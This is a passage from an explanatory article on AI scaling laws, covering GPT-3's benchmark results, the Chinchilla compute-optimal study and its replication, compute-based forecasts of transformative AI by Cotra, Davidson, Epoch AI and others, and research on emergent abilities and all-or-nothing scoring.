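| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% | 68.0% |
| HellaSwag (choosing the best ending) | 78.9% | 78.1% | 79.3% | 85.6% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% | 44.5% |

Several of the earlier systems had trained on thousands of examples of the specific task, and the best ones on the two question-answering tests could also look up documents. GPT-3 had neither advantage but matched or beat some of them. Its scores may be slightly too high, because a bug left some test questions in the training text. Brown and colleagues estimated that this made little difference on most tests.

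The LAMBADA results illustrate two ways in which extrapolating from small models can go wrong. Before GPT-3, other researchers had seen accuracy rise by only 1.5% when model size doubled, and had argued that more hardware and data were not the way forward. GPT-3 then beat the record by eight points without any examples. Putting examples in the prompt helped GPT-3 by ten points but lowered the accuracy of the smallest model by almost twenty. Someone who tested only the small model would have thought that examples did harm. The loss curve was smooth across all these sizes and gave no sign of the reversal. (Later work on predicting abilities from loss took up this problem.)

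### Chinchilla and the case for more data

After GPT-3, developers mostly followed the 2020 advice. They built larger models but kept training them on about 300 billion tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
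| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

The last model in the table came from a study at DeepMind, which had also built Gopher. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) argued in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that existing models were far too large for the compute used to train them. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate the best balance between model size and training data.

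In one method, the researchers trained each size of model for four different lengths of time, then used the training curves to find which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. In another, they chose nine amounts of compute and trained models of many sizes at each, adjusting the number of tokens so that every run used that amount. The loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models had too few parameters and larger ones had too little data. They also fitted a formula to the final losses of the runs from both methods.

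| Estimate | Best parameters grow as | Best tokens grow as |
|---|---|---|
| Training curves | *C*^0.50 | *C*^0.50 |
| Fixed budgets | *C*^0.49 | *C*^0.51 |
| Fitted formula | *C*^0.46 | *C*^0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | *C*^0.73 | *C*^0.27 |

With exponents of about 0.5, parameters and tokens should grow by the same factor. If compute increases tenfold, the model should be 3.2 times as large and train on 3.2 times as much text. The ratio of tokens to parameters then stays nearly constant, at about 20 according to the training curves. A model with 1 billion parameters should train on 20 billion tokens, and one of GPT-3's size on 3.7 trillion, twelve times as many as GPT-3 had.

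Equal growth also nearly removes the contradiction in the 2020 laws. If tokens grow as *C*^0.5, the loss can fall as *C*^(−0.048) under the data law, almost as fast as the compute law requires. But the supply of text must then grow much faster, which became a separate concern.

### The formula and what it gives for Gopher and Chinchilla

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β,

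with *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. *E* is the irreducible loss, which would remain for a perfect model with unlimited data. The next term is the extra loss because the model has a limited number of parameters, and the last is the extra loss because it trains on limited text.

Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same compute, so comparing them shows how the balance between parameters and data affects loss. For Gopher, the parameter term is 406.4 / (2.8 × 10¹¹)^0.34, or 0.052, and the data term is 410.7 / (3 × 10¹¹)^0.28, or 0.251.

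| Model | Irreducible loss | Parameter term | Data term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

By this formula, Gopher's limited data added almost five times as much to its loss as its limited size did. Shrinking the model to a quarter of its size would raise the loss by only 0.03, while training it on nearly five times as much data would lower the loss by 0.09.

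The best balance also follows from the formula. Substituting *D* = *C* / (6*N*) and finding the lowest loss for a fixed *C* gives the condition

α*A* / *N*^α = β*B* / *D*^β.

At that point, 1% more parameters lowers the loss by the same amount as 1% more tokens. For Gopher, the left side is 0.018 and the right side is 0.070, so 1% more tokens would have lowered the loss about four times as much as 1% more parameters.

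Chinchilla did better than Gopher, as expected. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6%, against 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. In 2021, a group of forecasters had predicted that the best score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla exceeded the later forecast in March 2022. It also needed only about a quarter as much compute to run as Gopher, because it had a quarter of the parameters.

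The comparison does not isolate the effect of the balance, because DeepMind also changed the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and how it split text into tokens. In a smaller test, the new training setup clearly beat the old one at the same model size. DeepMind also had only two comparable runs at large scale. However, a smaller experiment at 10²¹ FLOP compared the two recommendations under matched conditions. A model of 2.80 billion parameters, close to DeepMind's recommended size, reached a lower loss than one of 4.74 billion, close to the size recommended in 2020.

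### Why the two studies disagreed

Much of the disagreement came from how the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, changed during training. Developers usually lower it gradually so that the model settles into a good solution by the end. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, designed for a run of about 130 billion tokens, for nearly all their models. They estimated the loss after fewer tokens from values partway through the run, when the learning rate was still high. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a model reaches a lower loss if the schedule ends when the training does.

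The intermediate values therefore made short training look worse than it was. At a small compute budget, large models get the fewest tokens and this error affects them most, so the best model size appears smaller than it is. At larger budgets, runs come closer to the full schedule and the error shrinks. As a result, the best size appears to grow faster with compute than it does.

The 2020 study also used smaller models than DeepMind's. Many had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of DeepMind's had more than 500 million. DeepMind found that the best model size, plotted against compute on a logarithmic chart, followed a line that curved slightly downwards. A straight line fitted to small models would therefore overestimate the best size for large amounts of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that the Chinchilla rule could also overestimate it.

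Kaplan and colleagues also left the vocabulary out of their parameter counts because this made their trends cleaner, while DeepMind included it. The choice hardly matters for large models, but it matters a great deal for tiny ones. A model with two layers and vectors of 128 numbers has about 0.4 million parameters without the vocabulary and 6.8 million with it. Leaving out the vocabulary therefore makes growth in model size look steeper. A model of GPT-2's shape is 3,750 times as large as this tiny one without the vocabulary, and about 230 times as large with it.

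### What the replication corrected

DeepMind's three estimates disagreed more than the table of exponents suggests. At Gopher's compute budget, the fitted formula gave an optimal size of about 40 billion parameters, trained on about 2.4 trillion tokens. That is 60 tokens per parameter, three times the usual 20. The formula's uncertainty range for the parameter exponent was also suspiciously narrow, at 0.454 to 0.455, compared with 0.462 to 0.534 for the estimate based on fixed compute budgets.

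In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed part of DeepMind's data from the published plots and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped before reaching the best fit, that rounding had made the published constants less accurate, and that the uncertainty ranges were implausibly narrow. Their fit agreed with the other two methods.

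Rounding the formula's constants can by itself change the optimal model size substantially. With the published constants, the best model for Gopher's compute budget has about 32 billion parameters, compared with the 40 billion DeepMind reported from its own fit.

The replication therefore supports the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter but undermines the most often quoted constants. The losses of 1.99 and 1.94 above use those constants, so they are better treated as illustrations than as measurements. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also concludes that developers can rely on Chinchilla's guidance.

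The advice is robust partly because loss changes little near the best model size. The published formula gives a loss of 1.931 at its optimum of 32 billion parameters and 1.937 for Chinchilla, which is more than twice as large. Kaplan and colleagues had also found that models between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size need only about 20% more compute. A developer who expects many users can therefore train a smaller model on more than 20 tokens per parameter and spend less on each answer.

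Researchers still disagree about the best formula. DeepMind's Chinchilla formula adds the terms for parameters and data, so extra text lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. The 2020 study had proposed a formula in which the two interact. *Skaling* (2026) combines that interaction with Chinchilla's exponents. On one large set of training runs, the combined formula's error in extrapolating to larger models was 0.47, about a third of the Chinchilla formula's 1.48. In the most distant extrapolation, the kind forecasters depend on, the errors were 2.32 and 2.46, a difference within the margin of uncertainty.

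### Whether the returns are poor

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in his essay *The Scaling Paradox* that although scaling has been a huge success, the laws that inspired it show extremely poor returns. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he says that a developer has to double compute twenty times, about a millionfold increase, to halve the loss.

One reply is that compute is becoming cheaper and more plentiful. At the fourfold annual growth reported by 80,000 Hours, training compute rises a million-fold in about ten years. Better algorithms also get more out of the same compute. A loss that is too expensive to reach now may therefore be affordable in a few years. But part of Ord's point is that steady gains depend on exponential growth in inputs, which can't continue forever.

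The million-fold figure also depends on measuring loss from zero. If the irreducible loss is about 1.69, a model at 1.94 can never halve its loss and can only reduce the 0.25 above that floor. In the Chinchilla formula, with the best balance of model size and data, this excess falls as *C*^(−0.15), so ten times the compute removes about 30% of it and about 90 times the compute halves it. The smaller experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, with an exponent of 0.093, suggest that halving it takes about 1,700 times the compute. The Chinchilla estimate is uncertain because the formula's constants are faulty, but both estimates are much smaller than a million.

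Increasing compute tenfold from Gopher's compute budget lowers the best model's total loss from 1.93 to 1.86, a drop of less than 4%. Under the 2020 compute law, which has no floor, the loss would fall 11%. The total loss therefore flattens sooner than the 2020 law implies, even though the part that training can reduce keeps falling by the same percentage with each tenfold increase.

A small fall in total loss may still be valuable. Kaplan and colleagues suggested imagining that someone adds random tokens to every test passage. No model could predict them, so every model's loss would rise by a constant and every improvement would become a smaller percentage, even though the models would be just as capable as before. Only the gap between a model's loss and the lowest achievable loss would be very informative, and even a small reduction in that gap could reflect a large gain in quality.

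For example, Chinchilla's loss on a standard set of Wikipedia articles was about 4% lower than Gopher's (1.97 against 2.05), while its error rate on MMLU was 19% lower. The Wikipedia figure may overstate the difference in loss, because Chinchilla trained on more text and was more likely to have seen the articles. If so, the gain on MMLU accompanied an even smaller difference in loss.

It is harder to show that such gains repay their cost. In the discussion with Tremlett and Ord, Ben West raised OpenAI's argument that the cost of compute grows exponentially but so does the value of the models. OpenAI's charts showed its compute and revenue both roughly tripling each year. Ord replied that if compute caused the revenue, revenue would have to be almost exactly proportional to compute, which would be a strange coincidence in such a messy market. He thought it more likely that growing revenue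 determined how much compute the company could afford.

Ord's objection weakens the charts as evidence that scaling pays for itself. It does not show that the returns are bad, because a percentage change in loss has no fixed monetary value. The laws do establish that further reductions in loss depend on compute continuing to multiply. Ord takes no position on whether the laws will keep holding. Even if they do, developers could stop scaling pre-training because of the cost.

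### What the laws leave out

A forecaster can use these laws to estimate a model's loss before anyone trains it, but not to estimate its abilities. Kaplan and colleagues recognized this limit from the start, and compared loss to the overall growth of an economy, which can be smooth without showing which technologies drive it.

The laws contain no dates either, so how quickly the loss falls depends on how fast compute grows. Under the 2020 compute law, the loss falls by about 7% a year if training compute quadruples each year, and by about 2% if it grows only 1.5-fold.

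## 2020–2024: the first forecasts of general AI from compute

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute general AI would take by comparing the training of an AI model with the human brain and its evolution. Her draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, gave a median arrival date of about 2050. Later forecasters mostly kept her method of comparing the compute required with what developers could afford, but changed the inputs.

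Cotra forecast "transformative AI", which differs slightly from general AI. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, she defined it as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles in two and a half years instead of 25. To make the forecast calculable, she asked when a developer could afford to train a single model that would have this effect once many copies of it were working. Such a model could be somewhat less capable than a person overall.

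### The brain as a yardstick

The human brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between its neurons, and each fires about once a second. If a synapse performs roughly one operation each time it fires, the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith, who made this estimate, thought the true figure was probably between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷. Cotra assumed an artificial model would need ten times the central figure, mainly because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones.

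A supercomputer could already run at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second in 2020, but training a model takes far more compute than running it. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) explains Cotra's estimate of the training compute. A model that runs at this speed would have about 10¹⁵ parameters, and by the scaling trends of the time it would take about *H* × 10³⁰ FLOP to train. *H* is the "horizon length" in seconds, which is how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well.

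A model that predicts the next word gets feedback after about a second of reading. One that plays StarCraft gets feedback only when a ten-minute game is won or lost, and an animal's evolutionary success depends on its whole lifetime. Each of these periods, or horizons, yields one data point, so training on the same number of data points takes a thousand times as much compute if the horizon is a thousand times longer.

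Cotra did not know which horizon general AI would need, so she used three ranges. The short range runs from one second to about 17 minutes, the medium from there to about 12 days, and the long from there to about 32 years. The logarithmic midpoint of the medium range is about nine hours, or 3 × 10⁴ seconds. At that horizon, she estimated that training would take 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

She also made three estimates that do not use these ranges:

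- **Lifetime.** A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds, about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra thought this far too low, partly because neural networks had always taken longer than people to learn a task, and raised her median to 10²⁸.
- **Evolution.** Animals with neurons have existed for roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, with about 10²⁰ alive at a time. If each performs 10⁵ FLOP per second, about as much as a nematode worm, the total is 10⁴¹.
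- **Genome.** The model has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸, but runs at the speed of a brain and learns over a long horizon.

Epoch AI gives the following medians and weights.

| Basis of the estimate | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
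| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| All of these are far too low | – | 10% |

(Astral Codex Ten gives the short horizon 20% and the long horizon 15%.)

Cotra told Filan that the weights were the most subjective part. She gave less weight to scenarios in which a transformative model was already cheap to train, since someone would probably have trained one if it cost only a million dollars. Weighting all six estimates equally hardly changed the median, but it changed the chance of transformative AI within five or ten years. The combined estimate of the compute required spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

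### From a requirement to a year

The amount of compute a developer can afford depends on three trends. In 2020, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years and level off after falling a millionfold. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, and that cost to double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the estimate.

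Under these assumptions, the price of compute will have halved twelve times by 2050, so a dollar will buy roughly 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If the US economy grows by 3% a year, 1% of its GDP will be about $500 billion, enough to buy roughly 2 × 10³² FLOP. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every three years, that will achieve as much as roughly 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP would with 2020 methods. A developer could then afford to train the medium-horizon model but not the long-horizon one.

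Cotra's full calculation gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. In the post releasing the draft, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that many of the inputs were still uncertain and likely to change.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms of the report but still found it useful. He argued in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method sets limits on plausible dates. Training one enormous model is a crude way to build transformative AI, so the date when such training becomes affordable could serve as a rough upper bound. However, people using the forecast also needed to know how likely an early date was, and the report gave less than a 10% chance of transformative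 AI by 2030.

### Yudkowsky's objections

In December 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a long essay criticizing the report. He argued that nobody can infer how much compute general AI needs from how much the brain uses, because the two would use it so differently. He compared this to inferring, from the fact that the brain runs on about 20 watts, that general AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts.

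His main precedent was a forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010. Moravec had estimated the brain's processing power and extended the trend in computing power to find when computers would match it. According to Astral Codex Ten, computers reached that level in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

Cotra's defenders could reply that Moravec had overlooked the compute needed for training, which her report included. Yudkowsky thought this missed the deeper problem, which was that Moravec did not know how human-level AI would work and so could not know which computing requirements he had left out. He thought Cotra was in the same position.

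Later events partly support Yudkowsky. Google trained PaLM in 2022 with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the unadjusted estimate for a human childhood, and the model was far from transformative. Cotra had expected this, so she raised the estimate, but she based the adjustment more on judgement than on biology. Her higher estimates are still untested.

Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find a new method that would make the calculation irrelevant. Cotra's model included better algorithms, but only as a steady fall in the compute needed. Yudkowsky pointed out that if past progress had worked this way, developers could have matched GPT-2 using only methods from before the Transformer and about twice the compute. He thought this was plainly false. Later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support his view, since the LSTM fell further behind the Transformer as scale grew.

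Mark Xu, responding to the essay, suggested that each algorithm improves with compute only up to a limit, and that a new algorithm helps mainly by raising that limit. Computer chess fits this. Paul Christiano estimated that with modern software, the winner of the 1995 computer chess championship would have needed about 50 times less compute, while modern hardware would have cut the cost more than a thousandfold. By that measure, hardware mattered more. But no realistic amount of compute would have brought the 1995 software up to the standard of 2015. Compute can therefore drive most of the progress while still depending on new algorithms, but how fast algorithms improve depends heavily on which level of performance is considered.

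Yudkowsky expected new methods to bring general AI sooner than Cotra's median. He could not be sure, because new methods might need more compute or take decades to find. Most forecasters have since moved to dates well before 2050, so his view that Cotra's median was too late looks right so far.

No new method has replaced the Transformer. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) concludes that scaling paid off sooner than Cotra expected, without the shift to new methods that Yudkowsky had predicted. The best candidate for that shift is the use of reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length before answering. It changed what developers spend compute on, which Cotra's model did not account for, but the resulting models are still scaled-up Transformers. This supports Yudkowsky's warning about new methods but does not show that compute had become a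 poor basis for forecasts.

### Davidson's model: AI that speeds up AI research

Cotra assumed that chips and algorithms would improve at a set pace. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (January 2023), Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, instead used standard economic growth models in which more spending on research brings faster progress. In his model, investors spend more as general AI gets closer, which speeds up progress in both hardware and software.

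In this model, AI also does some of the research. Once it can automate a share of the tasks in chip design and AI development, those fields progress faster and produce AI systems that can automate more. This feedback starts well before general AI, because a system that can do only a fifth of the tasks already speeds up the work.

Davidson estimated how long AI would take to go from readily performing 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to performing all of them. According to Open Philanthropy, his best guess was that this would require 10,000 times as much effective compute. If effective compute grew at a steady 3.6-fold a year, the increase would take about seven years. Davidson expected it to take about three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, and expected significantly superhuman AI within another year.

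Davidson expected a fast transition partly because of a comparison with chimpanzees. Humans have much larger brains than chimpanzees but spend at most twice as long learning. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model three times as large also gets three times as much data. Davidson therefore suggested that tripling a model's size could improve its intelligence more than the step from chimpanzees to humans did. Yudkowsky's objection also applies here, since the argument assumes that size and learning time affect brains and neural networks in similar ways.

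According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's additions moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. They did not make the model right about the years since 2020, because AI had hardly begun to speed up its own development, a feedback effect that would matter mainly later.

### The Direct Approach: when a judge can't tell the difference

Epoch AI's "Direct Approach", also published in 2023, based its estimate on scaling laws instead of the brain. It estimates how low a model's loss would have to be before people could not distinguish long passages of its writing from human writing. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024) explains the method through a game in which a judge reads a text and decides whether a scientist or a model wrote it.

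In the Chinchilla formula, the excess above the irreducible loss measures how far a model's predictions differ from the real statistics of human text. An ideal judge trying to tell human text from the model's would gain evidence at about this rate with each token. Chinchilla's excess was about 0.25 per token, and going from 50% to 90% certainty takes ln 9, or about 2.2, so the judge would need roughly nine tokens.

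Real judges need more text than a perfect judge would, so Epoch AI multiplies the amount a perfect judge needs by a "slowdown factor". It counts a model as equal to a human scientist if a real judge would need more text than a typical scientific paper contains to tell the two apart. If a paper has 10,000 tokens and people need ten times as much text as a perfect judge, the perfect judge must need at least 1,000 tokens. For that, the excess loss has to fall to 0.0022, less than a hundredth of Chinchilla's.

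Excess loss falls as roughly *C*^(−0.15), so this would take 13 to 14 orders of magnitude more compute than Chinchilla. If people need a hundred times as much text as a perfect judge, it would take only about seven. The result therefore depends heavily on this slowdown factor, which Epoch AI proposed an experiment to measure but had to guess for the forecast. It depends just as much on the length of text that a model must imitate, which is also a matter of judgement.

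Epoch AI combined its guesses with projections of spending, chip prices and algorithms. It based its rate of algorithmic progress on image recognition, where the compute required had fallen about 2.5-fold a year, and adjusted that rate for other kinds of models. The forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2033 and 79% by 2100.

The estimate of compute is meant as an upper bound, because a judge could identify a model by small habits of style that do not affect the quality of its science, and because AI could transform research without imitating human papers. But the bound holds only if a model that writes indistinguishable papers can also do the research behind them. This assumption is doubtful, because a paper's text leaves out most of the months of experiments and abandoned ideas that led to it. The formula must also hold at losses far lower than any that DeepMind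 measured.

### Situational Awareness: counting orders of magnitude

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He compared the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 with the progress he expected over the following four years, rather than trying to calculate how much compute general AI needs.

Aschenbrenner estimated that effective compute had grown by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He expected more compute and better algorithms to each add about half an order of magnitude a year. He therefore projected another three to six orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about five. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", his term for removing obstacles that keep a model from using abilities it already has, for example by letting it use tools or work through a problem in steps.

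Leopold Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschool child and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student. He argued that another jump of the same size could plausibly produce a system able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

This comparison is the weak point of the argument. Cotra had told Filan three years earlier that she avoided such forecasts because different scales of progress give very different dates, and people who choose one tend to be overconfident. One person might describe AI as progressing from baby to toddler to first-grader, another might compare it with bees, fish and primates, and a third might measure the share of jobs it had automated. Aschenbrenner's growth rate of about tenfold a year was close to Epoch AI's later figures, but that does not establish how much more growth general AI requires.

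### The growth rate that proved too low

Another early critic of Cotra's report, the blogger Nostalgebraist, argued that its many estimates hid how much the forecast depended on one or two inputs. His main example was Moore's law, the long-running growth in the computing power of chips. If compute keeps getting cheaper indefinitely, any amount will eventually be affordable, even enough to repeat evolution. He briefly mentioned the forecast for algorithmic progress as another reason for doubt.

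Cotra's forecast of chip prices turned out fairly accurate, but her forecast of algorithmic progress did not. She had acknowledged doing "very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate because she expected progress to be harder on a broad task than on a narrow one with a clear benchmark.

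In 2025, John Crox compared the growth rates assumed by Cotra and Davidson with Epoch AI's data. Astral Codex Ten sets out the result:

| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The expected growth of effective compute and the measured growth of physical compute alone both happen to be 3.6. The 2.8 comes from dividing 3.6 by 1.3. Algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the error, measured in orders of magnitude. Crox's own summary gives a wider gap, from about 2.5-fold in Davidson's model to about twelvefold.

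GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and Astral Codex Ten describes the distance from there to general AI as about twelve orders of magnitude. At 3.6-fold growth, closing that gap takes

12 / log₁₀ 3.6 = 12 / 0.556 = 21.6 years,

and at 10.7-fold growth it takes

12 / log₁₀ 10.7 = 12 / 1.029 = 11.7 years.

Counting from 2020, the date moves from about 2042 to about 2032. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress would move it to about 2033, so that rate accounts for most of the change. The same calculation for each of Cotra's estimates gives the following times, counted from GPT-3.

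| Basis of the estimate | Years at 3.6-fold | Years at 10.7-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 8.1 | 4.4 |
| Short horizon | 15.3 | 8.3 |
| Genome | 17.1 | 9.2 |
| Medium horizon | 19.7 | 10.7 |
| Long horizon | 24.3 | 13.1 |
| Evolution | 31.5 | 17.0 |

At the faster rate, effective compute passed the lifetime estimate around the end of 2024, but economic growth did not become ten times faster. By the end of 2027, Aschenbrenner's forecast date, effective compute would still be slightly below the short-horizon estimate. He and Cotra therefore disagreed about both how much compute is enough and how fast it grows.

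The table also shows that the requirement still matters. At 3.6-fold growth, moving from the short to the long horizon delays the date by nine years, almost as much as the corrected growth rate brings it forward. At the faster rate, the delay is about five years. Astral Codex Ten argues, by contrast, that the choice of horizon makes little difference next to the rate of algorithmic progress.

This simple calculation assumes that growth of 10.7-fold a year will last and that better algorithms would arrive just as fast if compute grew more slowly. It also leaves out AI's own contribution to research. In Cotra's forecast, limits on spending, chip prices and algorithms slowed growth in later decades, which is one reason her median fell around 2052 rather than 2042. She also used a wide range of compute requirements and gave some probability to all of her estimates being too low.

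Crox updated his forecast with Epoch AI's numbers and a lower compute requirement. Astral Codex Ten says that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but those numbers alone moved Crox's date only from 2040 to late 2034. He also estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which in Davidson's model lowers the compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to about 2 × 10³² FLOP. The two changes together gave late 2028, and averaging several scenarios gave about 2030. Much of the shift therefore came from a judgement about what existing systems could do, which is harder to check than a growth rate.

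A better test of the inputs might have exposed the problem earlier. In 2022, a post on Astral Codex Ten changed the weights and several of the trends in Cotra's spreadsheet, which moved the median only to about 2065. The changes partly cancelled out, because they combined faster algorithmic progress with lower spending and a slower fall in chip prices, so the forecast looked more robust than it was. Marius Hobbhahn, another reviewer, correctly expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had assumed. He also criticised the model for using single values instead of ranges for the rates of progress in chips and algorithms, which made its forecast overconfident.

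Cotra revised her own forecast long before Crox's comparison. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) wrote that the original model implied about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036, and that she had since moved her median from 2050 to 2040.

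## 2022–2026: predicting abilities from loss and compute

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but not which tasks it will be able to do. Since 2022, several research groups have tried to predict these abilities. Some report average errors of about two percentage points, while others find no reliable trend on most tasks.

### Abilities that appeared suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) listed abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked, and called them emergent. Scores on tests of these abilities stay near random guessing until models reach a certain scale, then rise well above chance. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would have predicted that larger models would fail too.

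| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Solving maths word problems better by reasoning in steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Answering MMLU exam questions | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering truthfully where people often hold false beliefs (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
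| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The thresholds depend on the model and its training as well as the task. LaMDA needed about 10²³ FLOP to do the arithmetic that GPT-3 could do with a quarter as much. Even a LaMDA model with 40 million parameters did better at adding 8-digit numbers after extra training to write out intermediate steps.

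The Word in Context test shows how such a threshold can mislead experts. Given one example, GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Brown and colleagues, who built GPT-3, suspected that its design was at fault and suggested training a model that uses the words on both sides of a gap, as BERT does. Google then trained PaLM with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. PaLM beat guessing, even though it predicts the next token just as GPT-3 does.

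### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that an answer has *L* tokens, that the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and that it scores a point only if all of them are right. If the errors are independent,

task success = *p*ᴸ = *e*^(−*L* × loss),

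because the loss on a token is −ln *p*. For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.95 reduces the average number of wrong tokens in a ten-token answer by only 1.5, but makes a fully correct answer more than five times as likely. At a per-token accuracy of 0.50, the model gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it would probably score zero on a hundred-question test and seem to lack the ability altogether.

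Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers seemed to jump with scale. When they rescored the same answers by the number of wrong digits, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, they also found that even the smallest model did better than chance on the original all-or-nothing score.

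"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests from many research groups. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules. One gave a point only for an exact match, and the other only if the model ranked the correct option highest. For LaMDA, the jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

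The formula is approximate, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, because errors are not independent. If a model with a per-token accuracy of 80% always got either all ten tokens right or all ten wrong, it would succeed on 80% of tasks, not the 11% given by the formula. The size of the jump therefore depends on how errors cluster as well as on the length of the answer.

### What the objection leaves open

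Some jumps remain when researchers switch to a continuous score. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested models at several points during training on MMLU and C-Eval, a set of exam questions in Chinese. They scored the models by accuracy and by two continuous measures, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score. All three began to improve markedly only once the pre-training loss fell below a certain level, which conflicts with the LaMDA result.

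Chance may also affect whether a model acquires an ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained small models to add numbers, varying only the random seed, which sets details such as the starting parameters. On sums longer than those in training, the models' results fell into two clusters, even under a continuous score. If large models behave similarly, scale may determine only the probability that a training run produces a given ability.

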